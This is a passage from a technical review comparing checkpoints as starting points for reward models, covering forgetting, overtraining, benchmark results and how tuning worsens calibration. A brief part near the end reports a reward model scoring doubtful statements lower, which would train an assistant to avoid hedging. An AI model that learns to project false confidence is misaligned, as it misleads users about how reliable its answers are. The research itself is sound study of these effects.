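| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With 8,000 comparisons, adjusting the backbone gave worse results than leaving it fixed. With 40,000 it gave better results, and with 400,000 much better ones. The evidence of harm is thin, however, because it comes from one unfamiliar test. On a second, which used human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions, the two methods scored almost the same with 8,000 comparisons (67.6 and 67.7).

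Li and colleagues' results also suggest that whether to freeze the backbone depends on the training data. When they trained heads to prefer an accurate image caption to a copy with an altered detail, a frozen backbone did as well as full training. But unfreezing the backbone added 11 points when they trained on 15,000 curated preference pairs.

Feature distortion could make small experiments misleading. If tuning gives a checkpoint better features for grading, a random head could spoil some of that advantage before the comparisons have trained the head, and the tuned checkpoint would look less useful than it is. Yang and colleagues used only instruction-tuned starting models, so their results cannot show whether a base model would have lost less. Christian and colleagues suggest that protecting the old features, as Yang and colleagues' remedy does, may also protect the old biases. They found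 a large difference in values between Llama and Gemma graders trained this way, even after more than 630,000 comparisons.

### Overtraining and forgetting

Training a model for too long in one stage can also make it harder to tune later. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model. The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. It also scored about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge, and overall it was no better than a model with half as much pretraining.

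The cause seems to be that models become more fragile as pretraining continues. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models, the noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Past some point, this sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. They did not find the problem in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, although those models had seen far fewer tokens per parameter than the smaller ones.

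*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the fragility to the end of pretraining, when developers usually make the training steps smaller. The weights then settle where the loss curves more sharply, so later changes to them do more damage. In tests on four 1-billion-parameter models, instruction tuning always reduced general abilities. Larger steps during tuning reduced them more, even when the models fit the tuning data equally well.

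Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as faster both to learn new features and to forget old ones. Overtraining therefore does not reduce plasticity. An overtrained model might learn the raters' preferences quickly but still grade poorly, because it would lose knowledge it needs for unfamiliar questions.

Neither paper trained a reward model, and both varied the length of pretraining rather than the amount of tuning afterwards. A long SFT or preference tuning stage might make a checkpoint fragile in the same way, but that is an extrapolation. The small updates in reward model training should also limit any damage. Ouyang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000009 and found that raising or lowering it by up to 50% made little difference.

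Some kinds of tuning cause more forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models that had reached similar performance on a new task through SFT or reinforcement learning, and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model itself produced, which favours solutions close to its existing behaviour, whereas SFT can pull the model towards text it would rarely have written.

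From this result alone, one would expect SFT to harm a later grader most and reinforcement learning to do little harm. But the scores from Ahrabian and colleagues peaked at the SFT checkpoint, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. SFT seems to have added more that was useful for grading than it erased. Reward training resembles SFT in that its answers are fixed in advance and often come from other models, so it may cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning would.

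*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes Rejuvenation, a method meant to restore the ability to learn in checkpoints that have had too much SFT. It blends the overtuned model with its base model and resets selected neurons. The survey also cites research showing that a higher score after SFT does not reliably predict a better model after reinforcement learning. A better predictor was how often the model solved a problem at least once in many attempts. Another study in the survey linked poor results from reinforcement learning to overtrained checkpoints whose answers had become too similar.

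These findings may not carry over to reward models. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by producing varied answers and learning which ones earn more reward, so a checkpoint that keeps giving the same answer has little to learn from. A reward model learns from answers supplied to it, so the variety of its own answers has no direct effect. Excessive SFT would harm reward model training only if it also damaged the model's representations or its ability to change with further training.

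## Reward models trained on the same data from different checkpoints

Research on sequential training doesn't settle whether earlier tuning helps a reward model more than it harms it. The most direct test is to train reward models from several checkpoints on the same data and evaluate them the same way. Ahrabian and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both did this with a single lineage, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model and the checkpoints from the three stages of Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO and RLVR). Both found that every tuned checkpoint produced a better reward model than the base model did. But Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and RLVR made the checkpoint a worse starting point than it was after SFT, while Malik and colleagues found that these two stages made almost no difference.

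### Ten thousand rated pairs

For their main comparison, Ahrabian and colleagues used *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's set of about ten thousand pairs of answers, with five human ratings for each answer. They trained by regression instead of with the Bradley–Terry loss, minimizing the squared error of the head's predictions for all five ratings. They made two passes through the data and tried ten learning rates for each starting checkpoint. RewardBench needs a single score per answer, so they then searched for the weighting of the five ratings that ranked the most held-out pairs correctly.

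| Starting checkpoint | Tuning after pretraining | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93.9 | 53.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | SFT, DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 final | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 93.3 | 65.6 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Hermes 3 | SFT, DPO | 95.5 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta's full assistant tuning | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

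The overall score is the average of these three sections and Safety. The paper's summary gives a relative gain of 15.5% from SFT and a relative drop of 3–5% from the later stages. The SFT score is 11.3 points above the base score of 72.9. The DPO and final checkpoints score 2.6 and 4.0 points below the SFT checkpoint, or 3.1% and 4.8% of its score. SFT removed about two-fifths of the base grader's errors, and the later stages reversed about a third of that gain.

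Outside Safety, most of the improvement was in Chat Hard, where the base grader did little better than guessing. In Chat, the base grader was already right 94% of the time, so tuning could not raise its accuracy much.

Reasoning is the section where later tuning seems to do real damage. SFT raised the score by 6.7 points, but DPO and RLVR then lowered it by slightly more, leaving the final Tülu checkpoint 0.6 points below the base model. That is about nine items in 1,431, so the two are best treated as level. Hermes 3, which Nous Research made from the same base model with SFT and DPO, ended 5.1 points below it. That is harm in the stronger sense, because a developer who cared only about this section would have done better with the untuned model. But Meta's assistant scored 5.6 points above the base model, so finishing an assistant does not always do this damage.

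Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that preference tuning slightly degrades other abilities. The further drop after RLVR surprised them, since RLVR trains models on mathematics. They point out that only 31% of the Reasoning items are mathematical and the rest test code. However, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that RewardBench's usual scoring gives mathematics extra weight so that it counts as much as code. If Ahrabian's team followed that rule, half of the Reasoning score came from mathematics, which weakens their explanation. Ahrabian and colleagues left the question open and asked for tests on more lineages.

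### The same prompts with the Bradley–Terry loss

Ahrabian and colleagues also ran the experiment with the Bradley–Terry loss and a companion dataset. To build this dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had asked three to five people to choose between the two answers in each *HelpSteer2* pair, then dropped the pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear preference. This left 7,118 comparisons, 6,766 of them for training. Ahrabian and colleagues trained each reward model on these once, in batches of 64, which took only about 106 steps. They again tried ten learning rates for each starting checkpoint and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons.

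The resulting graders were much worse. The SFT start scored 62.1 on RewardBench, the DPO start 58.6, the final Tülu checkpoint 58.8 and Llama Instruct 68.7. The paper gives no figure for the base model under this loss, so these runs are evidence only about the later stages. The SFT start still beat the DPO and final Tülu checkpoints, by 3.5 and 3.3 points. But with this little training, changing the loss was enough to reverse the order of Tülu SFT and Llama Instruct, which went from one point behind under regression to 6.6 points ahead.

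The reward model started from the final Tülu checkpoint scored higher on Chat than the one started from the SFT checkpoint (78.5 versus 65.4), but lower on Chat Hard (38.6 versus 53.9). A reward model that scores well below 50 is systematically choosing the wrong answer, which in Chat Hard is often a polished reply to a slightly different question. Preference tuning may have left the backbone with a strong representation of polish, and 106 steps may have been too few for the head to learn when to discount it.

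That reading is uncertain because the team reported much more overfitting and instability with this loss. Falcon3-10B-Instruct scored 57.7 with it, compared with 85.9 under regression, where it was one of the best starting models. Several unrelated small assistants also scored around 40 in Chat Hard, so the pattern is not limited to Tülu's later stages.

The comparisons themselves were good enough to train a strong reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used them with the Bradley–Terry loss to train the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 91.5. In early tests, this instruct model was a better starting point than its own base model and the two base models NVIDIA had used for *HelpSteer2*. They give no scores for those tests, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

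They also tried a different kind of preparatory stage, training the model to predict helpfulness ratings before training it on the comparisons. This raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7, with similar gains under two variants of the loss. They reasoned that a warm start avoids the high initial loss of a model with an untrained head. However, the ratings also gave the model extra information about the same answers, so part of the gain may have come from having more data.

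### 350,000 comparisons

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while developing RewardBench 2, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained on two datasets, separately and together. The Tülu dataset has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 comparisons. The table shows the best reward model from each starting checkpoint when trained on both datasets combined.

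| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
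| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Tuning helped in both families. The Llama base model scored 3.3 to 7.9 points lower than the models tuned from it, and the Qwen base model scored 5.1 points lower than its assistant version. The three Tülu checkpoints scored within half a point of one another.

The largest difference among the tuned Llama checkpoints is between Meta's Llama Instruct and the three Tülu checkpoints. All four descend from the same base model and were trained on the same comparisons, but Llama Instruct scored 4.1 points higher than the best Tülu checkpoint. With the Tülu comparisons alone it scored 69.4, more than Tülu SFT scored with both sources. With both sources, it scored slightly higher than a reward model built from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu SFT model, which scored 72.2.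 The content of the tuning evidently matters more than the number of stages, but Meta's tuning and Tülu's differ in too many ways to identify which difference was responsible. Llama Instruct's higher score also did not make it the better reward model for training a Tülu model.

The Math results give little evidence that SFT damages the ability to grade mathematics. The SFT checkpoint scored 57.9 against the base model's 61.2, but the domain has 183 questions, so the gap is only six questions. The same checkpoint scored 62.3 when the team trained it on the Tülu comparisons alone.

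Model family affected Math scores more than assistant tuning did. The reward model trained from the Qwen base model scored 7.1 points higher than the one trained from the Llama base model, and starting from Qwen's tuned assistant added another 3.3 points. The reward model from that 7-billion-parameter assistant also outperformed the one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9. Most of what a reward model needs to grade mathematics well therefore seems to come from pretraining.

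Focus scores depended most on the choice of preference data. A reward model trained from Tülu SFT scored 71.3 with the Tülu data and 93.7 with the Skywork data. When both datasets were used, scores differed by at most 7.5 points across the Llama starting checkpoints. Earlier tuning can help a reward model recognise off-topic answers, but training on suitable preference data can do the same.

Scores on Precise Instruction Following rose by 8.2 points between the base model and the official assistant in both families. Training a model to follow instructions may also make it better at detecting responses that don't follow them. But Tülu's three checkpoints gained only 2.6 to 3.8 points, and the domain has just 160 items, so even the 8.2-point gain is only about 13 items.

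### Why Ties rose so much

Starting from a tuned checkpoint improved reward model scores most on the Ties questions, which reward a grader for giving equally valid answers similar scores. Starting from the assistant instead of the base model raised the score from 54.1 to 76.4 for Llama and from 71.1 to 87.6 for Qwen. An assistant has already been trained to answer many kinds of questions, which may make it better at detecting which differences between answers are relevant. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment does not show what changed inside the model.

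Ties counts for a sixth of the overall score. Without it, Llama Instruct's advantage over its base model falls from 7.9 points to 5.1, and Qwen Instruct's falls from 5.1 to 2.7.

The Ties score also varies widely. The Qwen assistant scored 62.4 when trained on the Tülu comparisons alone, 56.0 on the Skywork comparisons alone, and 87.6 on both. In another set of runs, a second pass through the Tülu comparisons raised its score from 47.5 to 62.4, nearly as much as assistant tuning appears to have added. The direction of assistant tuning's effect is believable because it is the same in both model families, but its size could easily be very different with another dataset or training schedule.

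Malik and colleagues describe Ties as a test of whether a reward model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. This is a looser sense of calibration than usual, because doubling all of a reward model's scores would make its predicted probabilities more extreme without changing its Ties score. The higher Ties scores of reward models trained from tuned checkpoints therefore don't show that their predicted probabilities are more accurate.

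### Do DPO and RLVR do harm?

The next table combines all the Tülu results. The first two rows are RewardBench scores and the others are RewardBench 2 scores, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Training data | Loss | SFT start | DPO start | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 rated pairs | Regression | 84.2 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| 6,766 comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 62.1 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
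| Skywork, 80,000 comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Tülu, 270,000 comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Both sources, 350,000 comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

The SFT checkpoint was the best starting point in every row except the last, where Malik and colleagues combined the two large data sources. It led by 2.6 to 4.0 points with the small datasets and by 0.7 to 1.5 points with either large source alone.

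The deficit was no smaller with 270,000 comparisons than with 80,000. This is evidence against a shortage of data as the explanation, because more comparisons should correct any effects of DPO and RLVR on the backbone that don't suit reward modeling. However, the Tülu comparisons were not new to two of the three starting checkpoints. The Allen Institute had already used them to train the DPO checkpoint, from which the final one descends. Training on them again might correct less than their number suggests.

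More data did not erase every effect of the starting checkpoint. After 350,000 comparisons, Tülu SFT was still 3.3 points ahead of the Llama base model and 4.6 points behind Llama Instruct. Under the toy model in the previous section, with its arbitrary λ of 1,000, the starting weights would have had an influence of about 0.3% by then. So if more data removed the harm from the later stages, it did not remove these other differences between checkpoints.

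The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. Malik and colleagues also tested 17 of their reward models on the original RewardBench, including two trained on the combined data, one from the SFT checkpoint and one from the final checkpoint. The model from the final checkpoint scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2 (68.5 to 68.0), but the model from the SFT checkpoint scored higher on RewardBench (85.9 to 83.7). That 2.2-point lead is more than half of the 4.0-point lead that Ahrabian and colleagues found, even though Malik and colleagues trained on about 35 times as many comparisons. Judging by RewardBench alone, one would conclude that the later stages still did some harm after 350,000 comparisons.

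The difference may come from what the benchmarks test. In the regression runs, the later stages lost the most on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which is mostly about code. RewardBench 2 has no code section. If DPO and RLVR made Tülu a worse starting point mainly for grading code, the effect would show up on RewardBench but mostly not on RewardBench 2. Nobody has published the RewardBench section scores for Malik and colleagues' reward models that would settle this.

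The two benchmarks can order the good graders differently even though their scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all 17 graders, because those scores covered such a wide range. The team had deliberately included some very bad graders, trained on comparisons with the preferences reversed, and one of them scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and 21.9 on RewardBench. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Ahrabian and colleagues had three doctoral students relabel 50 of the RewardBench items that their best graders most often missed, and the majority verdict matched the official label in 98% of cases.

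### How much effort and luck could explain

Malik and colleagues did most of their search for good training settings on the SFT checkpoint. On the Tülu comparisons, reward models built from this checkpoint scored from 49.8 to 63.5, depending on the learning rate and the number of passes. A reward model built from the final checkpoint scored 64.8 with one pass through the combined data and 68.7 with two. That 3.9-point difference is far larger than any difference between the three Tülu starting checkpoints in these experiments.

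An uneven search favours the checkpoint searched more thoroughly, so it could explain SFT's small lead with either source alone. It cannot explain why SFT had no lead with both sources. If anything, a more thorough search on the DPO and final checkpoints might have put them further ahead. Ahrabian and colleagues tried the same number of learning rates for every starting checkpoint, so this objection doesn't apply to their result, although they fixed the number of passes in advance.

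Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Two reward models trained from Tülu SFT with the same listed settings and data scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and two trained from Llama Instruct scored 72.9 and 71.9. A half-point difference between starting checkpoints is therefore no evidence that one is better, and a difference of 0.7 to 1.5 points is only weak evidence.

Reporting the best run adds to the problem, because the best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few even when the starting checkpoints are equally good. Repeated runs differ by about one point, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.85 points. The best of ten runs would then beat the best of two by about 0.8 points on average, which is about half of SFT's largest lead in the rows for a single large source. This is a rough estimate from only two pairs of runs.

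Ahrabian and colleagues report one score for each starting checkpoint, with no repeated runs. If their regression graders varied about as much as Malik and colleagues' did, chance would be unlikely to explain the 4.0-point gap between the SFT and final checkpoints, but it could explain the 1.4-point drop between DPO and RLVR. Graders trained on so little data may well vary more, and testing them all on the same questions does not reduce variation from training.

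The later Tülu stages are probably slightly worse starting points for a reward model trained on a small dataset, with most of the loss in RewardBench's Reasoning section. When the reward model is trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, the loss is too small to detect on RewardBench 2 but may persist on RewardBench. This evidence all comes from one model lineage, and Llama Instruct, a fully tuned model from a different company, can be at least as good a starting point as Tülu SFT.

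### Is the base model held back by its format?

The base model's disadvantage is much better established than the harm from later stages, but part of that disadvantage may come from the unfamiliar chat markers. Two passes over ten thousand rated pairs give a base model about 40,000 formatted answers to train on, while a single pass over 350,000 comparisons gives it 700,000.

The base model's deficit against Tülu SFT shrank from 11.3 points in the small experiment to 3.3 in the large one. The harder benchmark doesn't explain this, because SFT also closed a smaller share of the base model's gap to a perfect score: about 42% on RewardBench but only 9% on RewardBench 2. The format explanation and ordinary positive transfer both predict a shrinking deficit, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

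The section scores are evidence against format as the main cause. Unfamiliar markers should lower scores in every section, but in the small experiment the base grader scored 93.9 in Chat, just 1.4 points below the SFT grader. It did much worse in Chat Hard. A model that could not tell the request from the answer would not score 94% in Chat, though one with a mild formatting problem might, because the section is easy.

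A developer could separate the two explanations by first training the base model briefly on ordinary conversations in the chat format, with answers of mixed quality, and then comparing it with an SFT model. If the base model did as well as the SFT model, the benefit of SFT would come mostly from learning the format.

### Reasoning models as starting points

*Nemotron-Cascade* (NVIDIA, December 2025) also compares starting checkpoints, but they are different finished models instead of successive stages of training. NVIDIA trained each reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. No one appears to have repeated the earlier stage-by-stage comparison on another model lineage.

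| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.65 | 85.09 | 95.64 | 91.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.93 | 87.72 | 96.63 | 93.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 96.37 | 89.04 | 97.09 | 93.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 98.60 | 89.69 | 98.40 | 95.15 |
| WorldPM-72B | 97.77 | 86.40 | 98.36 | 94.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking mode | 29.05 | 46.27 | 49.24 | 46.38 |
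| Qwen3-14B, non-thinking mode | 94.69 | 87.94 | 94.52 | 91.72 |

Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer at once, depending on a setting in the prompt. A scalar reward model trained from Qwen3-14B scored below chance overall in thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, it scored 1.5 points lower than one trained from the Qwen2.5 assistant of the same size and slightly lower than one trained from the assistant with half as many parameters. NVIDIA reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was also a worse starting point than its Qwen2.5 counterpart.

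The failure in thinking mode shows how much the match between a checkpoint and its input format can matter. Both Qwen3-14B graders were trained from the same model on the same comparisons, but changing the mode moved the score by 45 points. NVIDIA suspected that its comparisons did not suit a model in thinking mode. The Chat score of 29.05 means that the grader preferred the worse answer in most pairs, which suggests that the training run went wrong. The result is therefore not good evidence of how reasoning training affects a model's ability to grade.

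The non-thinking result is more informative. NVIDIA attributes it to Qwen3's developers optimising mainly for tasks such as mathematics and code, and less for general human preferences. The section scores only partly support this. The Qwen3 grader scored 2.2 points below the Qwen2.5 grader in Chat, which fits the explanation, but it matched the Qwen2.5 grader in Chat Hard and scored 2.1 points lower in Reasoning, where it should have had an advantage. The final Tülu checkpoint also did worst in Reasoning after training on checkable problems. Being able to solve a problem does not necessarily help a scalar grader, which has to judge someone else's solution without working through it in writing. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 also had different pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

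Thinking mode is useful when the grader can reason before judging. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as generative judges. At every size, thinking mode made the judges more accurate on RewardBench's Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning sections, with the largest gain on Chat Hard, but used 1.3 to 2.9 times as much compute. A reasoning model can therefore be a good starting point for this kind of grader even if it is a poor one for a grader that scores without reasoning first.

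### Preference pretraining against assistant tuning

NVIDIA also trained reward models starting from WorldPM-72B, the largest model that Wang, Lin and colleagues had trained on forum preferences, and from the assistant Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The reward models that started from WorldPM did better early in training, but those that started from the assistant caught up and finished 1.1 points ahead.

The fading lead is consistent with positive transfer, but transfer alone would have left the two models level. About three-quarters of the final difference came from Chat Hard, where WorldPM got 15 more of the 456 items wrong. Forum votes may favor an appealing answer even when it misses part of the question. The grader might have had to unlearn this preference, as Anthropic suspected in its own experiments with website data. The difference is small enough that chance could also explain much of it.

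NVIDIA's training data may have made the starting checkpoint matter less in Chat Hard. Besides about 46,000 human comparisons from two public datasets, the data included specially constructed pairs. To make them, NVIDIA had one model rewrite a request so that it was slightly off topic and a stronger model answer the altered request. It then paired this answer with a weaker model's answer to the original request, and labeled the weaker model's answer as better. Chat Hard contains many pairs of this kind, and every working grader in the table scored above 85 on it, compared with 70.8 for the Tülu SFT grader trained on ten thousand rated pairs. The models also differ in size and family, but the graders probably learned from the special pairs some of what earlier tuning would otherwise have had to supply.

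NVIDIA's result is less favourable to preference pretraining than those Wang, Lin and colleagues reported. They saw gains on public benchmarks, and improvements of 4% to 8% in the Qwen team's internal evaluations when they added WorldPM to its RLHF pipeline. Both findings can be right, because NVIDIA compared WorldPM with a finished assistant, not with the plain base model. Preference pretraining may still be a good substitute for assistant tuning when a developer has only a base model.

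## What tuning does to the calibration of a grader

A grader can rank answers accurately and still be poorly calibrated. Instruction tuning and preference tuning often make a language model overconfident in its own answers. A generative judge can inherit this overconfidence because it keeps the output layer that the tuning changed. A scalar reward model lacks that layer and is usually trained with a loss that penalises false confidence, so it may not inherit the problem.

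### Measuring calibration

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. On 60 of them it gives its choice a 90% chance of being right, but only 45 of those choices (75%) are right. On the other 40 it gives its choice a 60% chance, and 22 (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

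A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. This judge was right 67 times in 100. If it gave 67% on every pair, its ECE would be zero, but its probabilities would no longer separate reliable verdicts from doubtful ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out this weakness and add that ECE depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), avoids the problem of rewarding a constant probability. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. The logarithmic loss used in Bradley–Terry training is also a proper scoring rule.

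### Language models before and after tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test in which an assistant trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning had pushed its predictions towards whatever earned the most reward. A single change, raising the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several tests. The temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If two options have raw scores 5 apart, the higher one gets a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1. At 2.5, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%, but the order of the options stays the same.

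OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also showed that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF. Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Current evidence therefore comes mainly from outside researchers who test open models.

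*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format. It tested six pairs of base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The tuned models answered once with a plain prompt and once with the usual chat markers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

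| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat format raised it by another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the format. Before the chat format was applied, the increase in ECE ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama model to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma model. In every family, calibration worsened less for the larger model.

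*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found larger calibration losses on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. Across seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 before tuning and 0.33 to 0.66 after. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 96%.

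The same Gemma model lost much less calibration in the MMLU test, partly because the two teams calculated ECE differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included the probability of every option, so the many wrong options that the model correctly rejected lowered the measured error. Hu and colleagues appear to have counted only the option the model chose. ECE values from different studies are therefore not comparable, although the direction of the change is the same in all 13 pairs.

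Results on other tasks are more mixed. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of models on 500 examples from MASSIVE, where a model has to identify what a user wants. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. It roughly halved the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, although in the MMLU-Pro tests it had raised their ECE from 0.04 to 0.47 and from 0.06 to 0.45. The intent study measured confidence by the probability of a whole written answer instead of a single letter, and the 3B base model started with an ECE of 0.220. Tuning therefore had more room to improve calibration than on MMLU-Pro, where the base model was already well calibrated.

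Base models can also be underconfident. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested predictions of outcomes that census data can't fully determine. With multiple-choice prompts, base models gave probabilities clustered around 50%, while tuned models often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Both were poorly calibrated. Asking for a numerical estimate instead improved calibration for most of the tuned models and made the difference between the two groups less clear. The judgments of a divided panel of raters are uncertain in a similar way, so a base model that is well calibrated on MMLU may not be well calibrated as a judge.

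### Why tuning causes overconfidence

One explanation is that pretraining and SFT both minimise a proper scoring rule on the next token, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, while preference tuning does not. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of a single model, Mistral-7B: the base model, an SFT version and a version that had also gone through DPO. They measured calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

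The RLHF formula from the section on sequential training shows how a well-calibrated reward can still produce an extremely overconfident assistant. Suppose 75% of raters prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the right reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The best solution multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e^(1.10/β). If the two answers began equally likely, the odds would end up at 3 to 1 with β at 1, matching the raters, but at 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, with β at 0.1. DPO has the same solution. Real training stops short of it.

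A tuned model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the share of raters who preferred it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference collapse and argues that it spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, attribute some of the damage to SFT itself. They tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on an instruction dataset from the Tülu 3 project and found worse calibration on MMLU. They argue that the tuning examples differ from the questions used to measure calibration, and that a model copes better with this difference when its features carry varied, independent information. According to earlier research they rely on,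 fine-tuning tends to make features more alike. Their mathematical result also assumes simple relationships among the features that may not hold in a real language model.

The proposed remedy, label smoothing, takes a little of the target probability away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all the options. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the correct one falls from 100% to 92.5%, and each of the others gets 2.5%. This penalizes large gaps between the model's raw scores. Smoothing reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy, but it helped Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters less than one with 8 billion.

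The two accounts differ on how much SFT harms calibration. Cross-entropy, the usual SFT loss, is a proper scoring rule only for the training data, so SFT could preserve calibration on similar requests and damage it on different ones. The teams also measured calibration differently, one using the meanings of free answers and the other using the probabilities of answer choices.

Reward models can encourage overconfidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations and ratings from volunteers. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements that expressed certainty and −1.86 for statements that expressed doubt. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to avoid hedging. People relied on statements that expressed doubt only 9.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for plain statements, so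 the reward model's bias against doubt may have come partly from its raters.

### Generative judges

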